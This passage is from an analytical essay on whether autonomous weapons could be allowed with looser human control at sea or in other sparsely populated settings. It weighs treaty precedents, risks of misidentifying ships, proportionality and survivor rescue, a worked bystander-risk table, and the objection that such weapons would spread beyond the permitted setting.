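These treaties keep the weapon out of a place altogether, whereas Protocol III restricts only its use. A nuclear warhead on the floor of the mid-Atlantic would be a violation whatever its owner intended, and the boundary does not move when people do. Under Protocol III, an army may store incendiaries beside a city and breaks the rule only if it fires them in prohibited circumstances. Looser control over autonomous weapons on the open sea would work much like Protocol III. A navy would own the weapon, train with it and carry it into port, and would have to stop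 its own crews from launching it near the coast. According to the proliferation objection, the same weapon could also reach other owners with less restraint.

Countries also gave up little by keeping the older promises. Submarines could hide nuclear missiles better than fixed launchers on the seabed could, and few armed forces had any use for a base in Antarctica. The countries inside the nuclear-weapon-free zones had given up nuclear weapons entirely, so for them the zone came close to Schelling's "none". A navy that wants autonomous weapons to use against enemy ships would have more reason to push the limits of what it is allowed to do.

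### Total bans under strain

Total bans also weaken when armies want the weapon badly enough. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. FCNL reports that officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and that Ukraine broke the treaty by acquiring and using them while still a party. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* counts 12 countries developing, producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines in 2025, including the United States.

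Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, warns of new threats of procurement and proliferation.

The five states that left the mine ban may lay anti-personnel mines again, but they are still parties to the amended mines protocol of 1996, which requires them to record the mines and to fence and guard any hand-laid ones that do not self-destruct. The United States never joined the ban and cites the same protocol in its 2025 policy. A weaker agreement can thus still constrain governments that have rejected a stronger one. The protocol may also have made the ban easier to leave, because states that left would still be bound by some treaty limits on mines. The withdrawals are too recent to show which effect matters more.

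### The choice of cases

The choice of precedents can determine whether limits on a weapon seem likely to last. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell 2025), a US Army War College paper, draws lessons for autonomous weapons from unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel mines and "signature" drone strikes. All three are notorious, and a reader who starts from them will expect limits to fail, while one who starts from the Antarctic and seabed treaties will expect them to last. Compliance also leaves less of a record than violations do, because nobody investigates an attack that an army decided not to make.

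The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a total ban, but its success may prove little. The Pentagon told the Senate committee that it had no "plans or desire" to develop the weapon. The ban also covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they use to find ranges and guide bombs. This resembles the seabed case, where states gave up a weapon in a place where they hardly wanted it.

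Mines and cluster munitions are strong evidence against judging a weapon only by who is nearby when an army uses it, but how far that evidence applies to another weapon depends on how long the weapon stays dangerous. An armed underwater vehicle that waits for months resembles a minefield much more than a missile that searches open water for two hours and then destroys itself does. Protocol III is the more relevant comparison for the missile, and its record suggests that problems would arise in places like the waters off a busy port, where a commander who wants to fire has to decide whether there are too many civilians nearby.

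## The case for looser control at sea and away from civilians

The modern case for relaxing control in sparse settings grew out of the argument over whether to ban autonomous weapons. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban in a 2013 essay subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". Judged by the ordinary laws of war, a weapon that would be unlawful in a city might be lawful somewhere emptier. George Lucas, a military ethicist who taught at the US Naval Academy, suggested that some of the most promising developments in military robotics would come in surface combat and anti-submarine warfare. UNIDIR quoted Lucas in 2015 and noted that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea, because it was relatively "uncluttered". Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the UN's disarmament office, wrote in the office's essay collection,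 UNODA (2017), that autonomous systems were already operating in "limited environments, such as the open seas". Ireland drew on the same reasoning in 2025 when it compared the open sea with a city.

### How the argument runs

One argument for looser control is that a weapon that misidentifies a fixed share of the objects it examines will strike fewer civilians where fewer are present. Sparrow and Lucas consider the "civilian footprint" on the high seas comparatively small, even counting cargo ships and yachts. It is smaller still underwater. Few civilian submarines resemble military ones in size or sound, and those few work mostly around oil rigs and cables.

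Warships are also easier to recognise than fighters on land. Radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and lasers distinguish military from civilian targets on land, and warships cannot hide among civilians as easily as fighters can. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that if robots ever become capable of distinction anywhere, they will become capable of it at sea.

Supervision is harder at sea, above all underwater. UNIDIR adds that a navy may not want a link even where it could have one, because transmissions can reveal a submerged craft's position and give an enemy something to jam or take over. These are reasons for navies to want to do without supervision, but they don't make doing so any safer. Without a link, a weapon's owners can't correct it, check that it still works or signal that the war is over. UNIDIR says that the greatest strategic advantage of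 these weapons may also be the greatest cause for concern.

Supporters of looser control therefore propose replacing supervision with limits set in advance. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier at the think tank CNAS, wrote that autonomous weapons might be acceptable if their users limited them in "geography, time and the targets being attacked", according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control*. In the UNODA collection, Neil Davison of the ICRC also listed the weapon's task, munition, environment and mobility, and how far a person can supervise it and intervene.

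Davison argued that limits set before activation cannot always replace supervision. Where those limits are not enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, people must be able to intervene while it is under way. Davison's examples were missile and rocket defences, whose users restrict the target, area and time and can also switch the weapon off. These examples support using prior limits alongside supervision. Whether prior limits can replace supervision depends on how predictable the weapon and its surroundings are, so much of the argument depends on actual conditions at sea.

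### Telling one ship from another

UNIDIR found that navies can already distinguish enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with high certainty. Sonar can pick up the sound of a ship's machinery and compare it with a catalogue of known signatures, which gives the ship's type, speed and direction. UNIDIR was less sure that this would work in congested water, where many craft may make noise at once.

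A ship's acoustic signature also changes as its parts wear out or after a refit, and new uncrewed craft may appear faster than navies can record them. A weapon that has been out of contact for three months still has the catalogue of signatures it carried at launch, so it gets worse at telling ships apart the longer it waits.

Sparrow and Lucas identified four kinds of ship that would be difficult for an autonomous weapon even with good sensors, including neutral warships. If two navies operate the same class of frigate, the weapon could not tell the enemy's ship by its size and radar profile, and would have to rely on the ship's recent movements and behaviour. A designer could avoid the problem by allowing attacks only on ships that are firing, but the weapon would then be of little use for an ambush or for keeping an enemy out of an area.

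Merchant ships are hard to classify because their status depends on what they carry. A boarding party could find out whether a freighter holds enemy troops or grain, but an autonomous weapon probably cannot search a ship.

The remaining two are warships that have surrendered and warships too badly damaged to fight. Crews signal surrender with flags, lights and changes in how they handle the ship, and a listing ship may be unable to signal. Sparrow and Lucas imagine that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon that autonomous weapons could recognise. UNIDIR saw significant technical obstacles to sensors that could detect every way a ship might surrender.

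How serious these last cases are depends on whether the system counts as a weapon or a vessel. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, Sparrow and Lucas regard its destruction as a tragedy but not a crime, whereas it is a war crime for a warship to fire on an enemy that has clearly surrendered. A navy might therefore prefer to call its armed underwater craft a weapon, because the officer who launched it would then be judged on what was known at launch. Sparrow and Lucas doubt this defence would still convince anyone if days rather than hours passed between launch and attack.

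### Harm in empty water

Proportionality also looks easier to judge at sea. There are fewer civilians to weigh against the military advantage, and naval battles usually involve fewer units than land battles, so it is more plausible that a computer could estimate the advantage of sinking one. Sparrow has argued that machines will be unable to make such judgements for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks they may come to make them better than people do.

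Sparrow and Lucas agree that two kinds of harm make proportionality difficult to judge even when few or no civilians are near. The first is harm to enemy sailors. The legal test of proportionality counts only harm to civilians, but Sparrow and Lucas hold that the ethical test also gives weight to sailors' lives. An attacker can rarely strike some of the people on a ship without endangering everyone aboard. The second is harm to the environment. Wind, waves and tides spread wreckage unpredictably, and people disagree about how much a reef or a spawning ground is worth. A supertanker can carry about two million barrels of crude oil, so one mistaken strike in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean could do a great deal of damage ashore. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that proportionality is harder than distinction for an autonomous weapon at sea.

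An empty sea makes matters worse for anyone who survives a sinking. Lifeboats and fishing vessels may be close by near a port, but in mid-ocean the machine that attacked the crew may be the only possible source of help. Seafarers have a long-standing duty to rescue people in the water, including enemies, when they can do so without serious danger to themselves. Nobody expects a cruise missile to pick up survivors, and the same would probably be true of a small autonomous weapon. A large armed craft that stays at sea for months is closer to a ship, and Sparrow and Lucas suggest that it might have to carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons, although using them could reveal its position. UNIDIR thought that navies were unlikely to design such craft for rescue.

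Sparrow and Lucas point out that the duty to take feasible precautions might be stricter for an uncrewed craft than for a crewed submarine, because no crew is at risk. The craft could use active sonar, release sensor buoys or even surface to identify a target, and it could wait for a person's permission to attack. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out fully autonomous attacks at sea. A navy could reply that losing the craft might endanger friendly forces that depend on it. Sparrow and Lucas expect that governments will have to negotiate the balance between these considerations.

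They also considered a compromise: the weapon would request human approval only when the risk of hitting the wrong target exceeded a set threshold. The weapon would then have to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which may be no easier than recognising the target. It would also need the communications link that the navy wanted to do without.

Autonomous weapons can be dangerous even where there are no civilians. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, describes Sea Hunter, a 132-foot American vessel built to track submarines for months without a crew, which had recently sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Klare warns that if groups of armed successors closed in on a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, its captain might think a first strike was beginning and fire the missiles rather than lose them. Missile submarines hide in remote water, so the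 absence of civilians does not reduce this risk. UNIDIR was similarly concerned that in peacetime, an autonomous craft beyond communication range might attack another country's warship by mistake and start a war.

### How empty the sea is

Most larger ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Some vessels are not required to use it and others switch it off, so maps based on AIS alone make the sea look emptier than it is. To find the missing ships, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, searched five years of satellite radar images and checked the ships they found against AIS records.

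Satellite radar detected about 63,300 vessels at any given moment between 2017 and 2021. Of the industrial fishing vessels, 72 to 76% did not appear in public tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), nor did 21 to 30% of other vessel activity. Almost no vessels were publicly tracked off Bangladesh, yet the radar showed fishing boats following the underwater canyons spreading from the Ganges Delta. A navy has its own radar, aircraft and satellites, so a commander would not depend on public data, but anyone who used AIS to certify that a search area was clear could be badly wrong.

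The same study also supports the claim that much of the sea has little vessel traffic. Half of all the activity took place in less than 3% of the grid squares, each about 11 km across. The survey covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mainly coastal waters, which held more than three-quarters of the world's industrial activity. The surveyed waters averaged slightly more than one vessel per 1,000 square km. If the rest of the ocean contains the remaining quarter, it averages roughly one vessel per 14,000 square km, about the area of Northern Ireland. These figures leave out small boats, which the radar does not reliably detect.

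Ships that do not broadcast also seem to use much the same waters as ships that do, at least in the open ocean. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined AIS with radar images of almost 1.2 million square km of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. A commander who knows where the broadcasting longliners are fishing therefore has a fair idea of where the others are likely to be.

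Tracking data deteriorates once fighting starts. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, JMIC (2026), a centre that warns merchant ships of threats, reported abnormal AIS positions for several hundred vessels around the Gulf. Many appeared to be moving faster than large commercial ships can.

Merchant ships also keep sailing through war zones. By 3 December 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had confirmed 151 incidents involving ships in the region since 28 February, including 34 in October, and the deaths of 26 seafarers (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Confirms More Than 150 Ship Incidents as Attacks Surge*). The true number of incidents may be higher, because the IMO says ships in "shadow fleets", which carry sanctioned oil, tend not to report attacks (Shehadi, 2026, *Attacks on ships in Strait of Hormuz*).

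The Black Sea has been dangerous too. Reuters' *War Widens in the Black Sea* (2026) counted seven strikes on cargo ships near Romania and Bulgaria in October. PBS News' *Drone strikes in the Black Sea raise fears of Russian escalation* (2026) reported that by mid-October, drone attacks had killed two people and left at least 25 missing in the two countries' exclusive economic zones, which extend far beyond their territorial waters.

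These attacks are weak evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would mistake a freighter for a warship, because many of them look deliberate. Iran keeps a list of ships it accuses of breaking its transit rules, and Schuler reports that about 43% of the vessels in reported incidents were on it. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service sent naval drones against the tanker *Dashan* (TWZ, *Russian Retaliation Strike Raises Stakes In Black Sea Shipping War*). Days later Ukraine's navy accused Russia of deliberately hitting the *Viva*, a Turkish ship carrying sunflower oil, "in the open sea" (Maritime Professional, *Ukraine Says Russian Drone Attack Hit Civilian Vessel*, 2025).

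They do weaken the claim that targets at sea are distinctive. That claim depends on navies wanting to sink warships. A belligerent that wants to stop its enemy's oil exports will write a target profile for tankers, and tankers look much alike on radar.

A commander also can't rely on danger to keep civilian ships away. Sparrow and Lucas predicted that ships might avoid areas where autonomous weapons were operating even if accidents were very rare, which would damage freedom of navigation. Fear does keep many ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, where traffic in late November 2026 was about 65% below its pre-war level, but there were still 339 transits in a week. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Ship Attacks Reach New High in October* (2026) attributes owners' growing willingness to load in the Gulf partly to freight rates above $1 million a day. Other crews had no choice about being there, and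 an evacuation in June brought out 136 ships and about 2,900 seafarers before the IMO paused it, according to the agency's *Middle East* page.

### Time against traffic

The calculation depends on the size of the search area as well as on traffic, and that area grows with time, as the Tomahawk's did. For example, a target moving at 20 knots can be anywhere within about 1,080 square km half an hour after the last sighting, and within about 155,000 square km after six hours.

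Suppose the weapon examines every bystander ship in that area and has a 2% chance of wrongly attacking each one. With n bystanders, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is P = 1 − (0.98)^n. At a density of 0.5 ships per 1,000 square km, n is about 0.5 after half an hour and 78 after six hours. The table also covers three other densities: the rough average for the ocean beyond the surveyed waters, ten times the density in the basic example, and the density of the busiest fishing ground that Paolo and colleagues found, west of the Korean Peninsula.

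| Ships per 1,000 square km | Risk after half an hour | Risk after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (rough open-ocean average) | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.5 (basic example) | 1% | 79% |
| 5 (ten times denser) | 10% | over 99% |
| 40 (busiest fishing ground) | 58% | over 99% |

Supporters of looser control are right that, for any given delay, emptier water is safer. But half an hour in water with 5 ships per 1,000 square km carries less risk than six hours in the average open ocean, which has about a seventieth of the traffic. A rule based only on location would allow the more dangerous mission and forbid the safer one. Shorter missions are not always safer, though, since half an hour over the busiest fishing ground carries more risk than six hours in the average open ocean.

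The 2% error rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.2%, the six-hour risk in the basic example falls from 79% to about 14%. The formula also treats each identification as independent. In practice, a weapon might always mistake one class of ferry for a destroyer but never a container ship, in which case the risk would depend on whether a ferry of that class was in the area. The weapon might also find the real target early and stop searching, which would lower the risk.

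A commander could forbid the weapon to search more than 1,080 square km, however old the sighting. After six hours, that would bring the risk to bystanders in the basic example back to about 1%. But if the target were equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, the weapon would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Tight limits protect bystanders partly by making a long-range weapon useless against a target that nobody has seen recently, and a navy at war will be tempted to loosen them. A fresh sighting or a working data link reduces the search area without making the weapon less likely to find its target.

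### Deserts and closed airspace

A desert may have as few civilians as the open sea, and a truck crossing it at 37 km/h (20 knots) could be anywhere in a circle the same size as the ship's, but targets in the desert are much less distinctive. Klare notes that fighters in recent wars have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins, which makes them almost indistinguishable from civilian vehicles. Each inspection would put a herder's truck at greater risk than a freighter, so a desert would have to be emptier than the sea to be equally safe. The argument is stronger for a formation of tanks, because few civilian vehicles resemble a tank.

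Governments can close airspace to airliners, and aircraft are easy to detect, but aircraft move much faster than ships. A jet flying at 480 knots travels 24 times as far as a 20-knot ship in the same time, so the area where it might be is 576 times as large. Closing airspace to civilians also doesn't protect allied pilots, as the Patriot system's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq showed. Looser control is easiest to justify against incoming missiles, since they have no crew and the engagement lasts seconds.

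### The objection from dignity

One objection to looser control at sea applies even where there are no civilians. Davison describes a point at which people are so far from an attack in time and space that computer processes have effectively replaced their decisions about life and death. This concern goes beyond compliance with IHL and draws on the Martens Clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. The clause protects combatants as well as civilians, so it applies to the crew of a destroyer.

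Sparrow and Lucas report a related view, that distinction and proportionality are demands on the person who decides to use force. On this view, if human will is absent when the weapon attacks, the attack cannot meet those demands, however few mistakes the weapon makes, so better sensors or emptier water would not remove the objection.

A defender can reply that the weapon targets a ship, matching a radar signature to a hull, and never classifies a person as a target. Even prominent critics give this distinction some weight. According to Computer Weekly, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants an outright ban on weapons that target people using sensor input alone, but would make limited allowances for systems that remain under meaningful human control.

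The reply works against the complaint that a machine reduces a person to a pattern of data. It works less well against the complaint that nobody decided on these deaths, because most of a destroyer's crew may die with it. The commander did decide to sink an enemy destroyer, and crews have long died from torpedoes and missiles launched by people who never saw them. But how far the commander decided on the crew's deaths depends on how specific the decision was. An officer who fires at a ship located ten minutes ago has chosen that ship and its crew, whereas one who leaves a weapon in place for three months has approved the death of whichever crew happens to come by.

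The objection does not apply to targets without a crew. Klare describes an American plan to operate fewer crewed warships alongside many uncrewed ones, so such targets should become more common. But a weapon searching by radar may not be able to detect whether anyone is aboard.

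## The objection that the weapons will spread beyond the permitted setting

The case for looser control at sea depends on navies keeping the weapon at sea, and critics doubt that they would. An officer allowed to fire an autonomous weapon only over open water might fire it into the approaches of a port if a battle were going badly. The weapon might also reach a government or an armed group that never accepted the limit. The proliferation objection combines these two worries, and it applies to any limit based on setting, whether that is the sea, a desert or closed airspace.

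### How the objection developed

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, an early report calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. They used the term for weapons that would select and fire on targets without meaningful human involvement. Opponents replied that a ban would be too broad. The lawyer Michael Schmitt pointed out that some battlefields have no civilians, and others suggested that an autonomous weapon might lawfully destroy a mobile launcher carrying nuclear missiles.

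*Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) argues that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Its example is cluster munitions, whose defenders often described a strike on a lone military target in an empty desert while armies were widely using the weapons in populated areas. The example shows that the existence of a lawful use does not reliably predict how armies will use a weapon. It is weaker evidence that a legal limit on where a weapon may be used would fail, because no such limit on cluster munitions ever took effect.

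A year later, artificial intelligence researchers warned that autonomous weapons would spread. They announced an open letter on 28 July 2015 at the opening of an AI conference, and Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists more than 34,000 signatures. In the text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015), the signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. The signatories expected that terrorists and dictators would eventually have them too.

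By 2016, opponents of a ban had proposed allowing the weapons in settings that included deserts, the undersea environment and the airspace in which defences intercept rockets. In *Making the Case*, published that year, Human Rights Watch argued that a rule limiting the weapons to certain locations would fail in two ways. Governments that had accepted the rule might break it "in the heat of battle or in dire circumstances". Repressive governments and armed groups might acquire the weapons, ignore the rule, and alter or override any programming meant to enforce it.

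The most recent version of this objection is narrower. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to policing, armed groups, criminals and terrorists. It did not extend this warning to weapons that target warships or missiles, which it would allow under restrictions.

### The steps of the argument

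The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. A weapon that works in the permitted setting will often work outside it.
2. Once an armed force stocks the weapon, it may use it elsewhere under pressure, or somebody else may buy, copy or capture it.
3. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much control a person exercised over a strike, so violations are hard to prove.
4. A limit on where people may use the weapon therefore protects civilians less than a limit on the weapon itself.

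Even a little misuse could undo much of the benefit of a context-based limit. In the earlier example, a half-hour search carried about a 1% risk of a wrongful attack in quiet water and a 58% risk over the busiest fishing ground. If a navy makes 100 launches in quiet water, it can expect about one wrongful attack. If it sends two of the 100 to the fishing ground instead, it can expect about two (98 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.58 ≈ 2.1), and those two launches account for more than half of the expected total.

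The result depends on where the misdirected weapons go. The same two launches would raise the average by less than a fifth in water only ten times as busy as the quiet water. The result also depends on how often misuse happens, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

### Whether the weapon works elsewhere

A small drone that uses a camera to find people or trucks can do so over either a desert or a town, although it will make more mistakes over the town. An army that bought such drones for the desert could use them in a city the next day without modifying them.

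A weapon that recognises only warships is much harder to turn on people. The Captor mine listened for submarines, so it would have been useless for attacking a crowd. An anti-ship missile that looks for one class of destroyer would find no target in a city. The ICRC proposes a related limit, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, because the status of such objects is unlikely to change before the weapon strikes.

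However, a narrow target profile restricts only what the weapon aims at. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) calls the Israeli loitering munition Harpy probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon. Harpy selects and attacks radar signatures without human supervision. A military radar may stand in a desert or beside a block of flats, and a weapon that detects only the signal would attack in either place.

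The target profile may also be easy to replace. Captor's users loaded its target signatures, so someone with the right equipment could presumably have loaded different ones, although its sonar still limited what it could detect. The US Navy made a larger change when it converted the anti-ship Tomahawk for attacks on land. A weapon's original owner can therefore adapt it for another setting, but an armed group that captured one missile would find this far harder.

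The first step is therefore convincing for weapons that target people or ordinary vehicles, but much less so for weapons that target submarines or warships. Anti-ship weapons could still do harm outside the permitted setting, but mostly by striking the wrong ship or bystanders near the intended target.

### An owner under pressure

A government might break a limit it sincerely accepted in peacetime. Human Rights Watch expected competition to add to the temptation, because a country trying to keep up with its enemies would have reasons to field weapons with untested or outdated features. The organisation also thought governments would be reluctant to give up a technology after investing heavily in it.

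Electronic jamming creates a more immediate pressure. If an enemy cuts the radio link to a drone, the operator can no longer choose or confirm its target, so the commander has to accept losing many drones or let software finish the attack. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), artificial intelligence already helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

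Ukraine accuses Russia of going further by letting artificial intelligence choose a drone's final target. Ukraine's military and its investigators believe they can prove this from the wreckage of several drones. One of them, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by the New York Times, presents the deaths as fact and the role of artificial intelligence as Ukraine's conclusion. Even if Ukraine is right about the software, the drone killed these people when it crashed, so the case does not show that a machine chose them as targets.

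Ukraine is developing similar technology. In the Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), Martyshchenko quotes someone praising software that can detect a target from a kilometre away when its user cannot see it. Such software helps with finding and aiming. If a pilot then picks the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone does not meet the GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. The report's title suggests something closer to full autonomy, but a headline quotation does not establish how often Ukrainian forces attack without a person choosing the target.

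The war has also changed what people are prepared to defend in public. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should balance survival against ethics, and even whether ethics is a luxury. On the other side, McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Both pieces are opinion rather than evidence of what soldiers do, but both describe pressure toward less human control.

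These cases support the claim that armies under pressure hand more of the targeting to software. They do not show a context-based limit failing, because no treaty had confined autonomous weapons to a particular setting. Russia has opposed any new law on the subject, and told the Geneva talks in 2019 that faithfully implementing existing law would be enough.

An owner can also change a limit instead of breaking it. President Trump twice cancelled the limit that allowed landmines only in Korea, so no commander would have had to disobey orders to use them elsewhere. A treaty would slow such changes, but the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty show that governments can withdraw when they feel threatened.

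### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can build an area limit into the weapon so that it switches itself off outside specified coordinates. This answers part of the worry about misuse. A frightened or careless crew could not fire the weapon into a port if the software prevented it from arming there, and they might have neither the tools nor the authority to change that software.

The government that owns the software could change it, perhaps within hours. Human Rights Watch warned in 2016 that a new owner might do the same. An area limit in software also depends on accurate navigation, and an enemy can jam satellite signals or send false ones. A weapon several kilometres off course could search the wrong side of the boundary even if no one had tampered with it.

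Some physical limits are harder to remove. A missile with fuel for half an hour cannot search for six hours, whatever its software permits. A sonar that detects only sounds in deep water will not detect a person on land. These limits restrict time and targets better than they restrict place. A missile with a small fuel tank will fly just as far near a harbour as in mid-ocean, so an owner determined to fire it near civilians could still do so.

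### From the army to the police

Police forces complicate the distinction between the first owner and a new user. A government may buy an autonomous weapon for its army to use in war and later give it to its police. The transfer crosses no border, so export controls have no effect, and a treaty that applied only in armed conflict would not cover the police.

Human Rights Watch suggested in 2016 that police might use such weapons to fight crime, manage protests or control riots. Under human rights law, police may kill only to protect life, as a last resort and with force proportionate to the threat. The organisation doubted that anyone could program a machine to make those assessments in every situation. It was also concerned that rulers could use autonomous weapons in place of human troops, who sometimes refuse to shoot at their own people.

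In August 2026, the ICRC made a similar warning about weapons that target people, saying that police use of them would probably be incompatible with human rights law. It concluded that states should prohibit such weapons rather than restrict where armies use them. The warning does not apply easily to torpedoes, because no police force needs a weapon that hunts submarines. However, a coast guard might want an uncrewed armed boat, and its software might have to distinguish smugglers from fishermen.

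### How the weapons reach new users

Sauer prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation". "Proliferation" suggests that a weapon spreads outward from one or a few sources, as nuclear weapons technology does. "Diffusion" describes a spread from many sources in every direction, which Sauer thinks fits autonomous weapons better because much of the hardware and software is widely available, often commercially. The difference matters for policy because governments can watch a few suppliers but not everyone who sells cameras, small motors and computer chips.

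It is also hard to say exactly what is spreading. Sauer quotes Maya Brehm, who observed in a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law and human rights, that some parts of an autonomous weapon system are intangible and can be in different places. This makes it unclear where the weapon begins and ends. A supplier could send targeting software over a network to someone who installs it on a drone bought elsewhere, without a finished weapon crossing a border.

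Sales and gifts are the simplest way for whole weapons to reach new users. Argentina's Exocets, for example, came from France. A limit on use does not prevent such transfers. The Korea-only policy restricted what American troops could do with landmines, but it did not stop the United States from supplying them to Ukraine. A navy that limited its autonomous weapons to the open sea could still sell them to a country with a crowded coast, unless a separate rule prevented it.

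A buyer might not check whether the weapon suits the place where the buyer will use it. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons they acquire, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process. A seller might test a weapon against the ships that pass through its own waters, and a buyer without a review process might use it among fishing boats that the engineers never considered.

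Weapons can spread through capture and copying even if their owner never sells them. If a drone crashes without destroying itself, the enemy may be able to study it. Ukraine examined Russian wreckage to learn how the drones chose their targets, but an engineer could study the same parts to copy them. A torpedo that sinks in deep water would be much harder to recover, but software can leak even when no weapon crashes.

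The researchers' comparison with the Kalashnikov fits cheap drones far better than heavy naval weapons. An armed group can hide a small drone in the back of a truck and launch it from there. To use an anti-submarine mine, the group would need a suitable vessel, target signatures and a reason to attack a submarine. The researchers were right that neither weapon depends on scarce nuclear materials, but cost and usefulness also determine which weapons spread.

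The ICRC based its August 2026 warning about armed groups on experience with other weapons, which people have acquired, modified and misused. That experience is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it is not a documented case of an armed group obtaining an autonomous weapon from a state and using it outside the setting the state had approved it for.

### Whether a ban would stop the spread

Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued in 2014 that a treaty should prohibit development and production because the existing law of war deals mainly with use. If nobody makes a weapon, nobody can sell it to a dictator or leave it behind for an armed group to find. They also expected a ban to stigmatize the weapons and thereby influence states outside the treaty.

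Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, disagreed with the researchers who wanted a ban. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he argued for regulation instead, with "serious efforts" going into domestic and international arms control. Under this approach, a government could keep weapons it considered useful and try to prevent dangerous users from getting them.

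If Sauer is right about diffusion, both proposals are weaker. A production ban could stop the spread of a sophisticated torpedo, because few countries can make one. It would do much less to stop an armed group from buying a commercial drone and adding targeting software, and export controls have the same weakness. Both policies work best against heavy weapons made in a small number of factories, which are also the weapons least likely to spread widely.

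A ban could still help by keeping the best versions off the market. Large armed forces can afford testing, sensors and training data that an armed group cannot, so a group that had to build its own weapon would probably get a worse one. But a worse weapon may be less able to tell a soldier from a civilian, so the effect on civilian casualties is hard to predict.

### What outsiders can verify

The Cold War superpowers could count missiles and launchers to check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties. Sauer argues that counting does not work for autonomy. Almost any weapon could have autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on human input. Two drones could look identical even if only one required a person to approve each attack.

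Human Rights Watch argued against regulation on the grounds that it would be harder to enforce than a complete ban. If some uses were lawful, monitors would have to determine in every case whether a government had followed the rules, whereas under a ban they would only have to establish that someone had used an autonomous weapon.

Establishing that would still be difficult. Ukraine had the wreckage of several Russian drones, but the claim that software had chosen their targets was still Ukraine's own conclusion when it became public seven weeks after the crash in Zaporizhzhia. An examination may show what the software could do, but it may not show whether a person confirmed the target that day unless the weapon or its control station kept a record and investigators could obtain it. A government accused of breaking a ban could say that an operator had approved the strike.

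It is often easier to check where a weapon was used than how much control its operator had. If a missile hits a ferry outside a port, journalists and satellite companies can usually establish where it happened. A rule that banned certain missiles from coastal waters would therefore be fairly easy to monitor. A rule that allowed them near the coast only under direct control would be much harder to monitor, because investigators would also have to find out what the operator did.

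This difficulty also applies to the judgement-first view, which Human Rights Watch put forward in May 2025. A duty to exercise human judgement is also a rule about use. If one officer considers a target for ten minutes and another presses a button without reading the screen, the wreckage will look the same. An armed group that ignored a limit on location would presumably ignore a duty of judgement too. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the Harvard clinic listed the threat of proliferation separately from its arguments about control. There is good reason to separate them, because someone can believe that every attack requires human judgement without believing that such a rule would be easier to enforce than a limit on location.

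A ban on autonomous weapons does not entirely avoid the difficulty either. If the treaty defines the banned weapons by their lack of meaningful human control, inspectors must assess that control before they can tell whether the ban applies. Sauer notes that some people regard banning autonomous weapons and requiring human control as two aspects of the same policy. If a weapon could easily be switched between autonomous and human-controlled operation, an inspector would face much the same problem under either rule.

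### Why the objection does not apply to every weapon

Opponents of the proliferation objection can reply that if the possibility of misuse were enough to justify a ban, very few weapons would remain legal. An army may use artillery against a tank in an empty field and later against an apartment block, but few people conclude that governments should ban artillery. Most of the law of war governs how soldiers may use permitted weapons.

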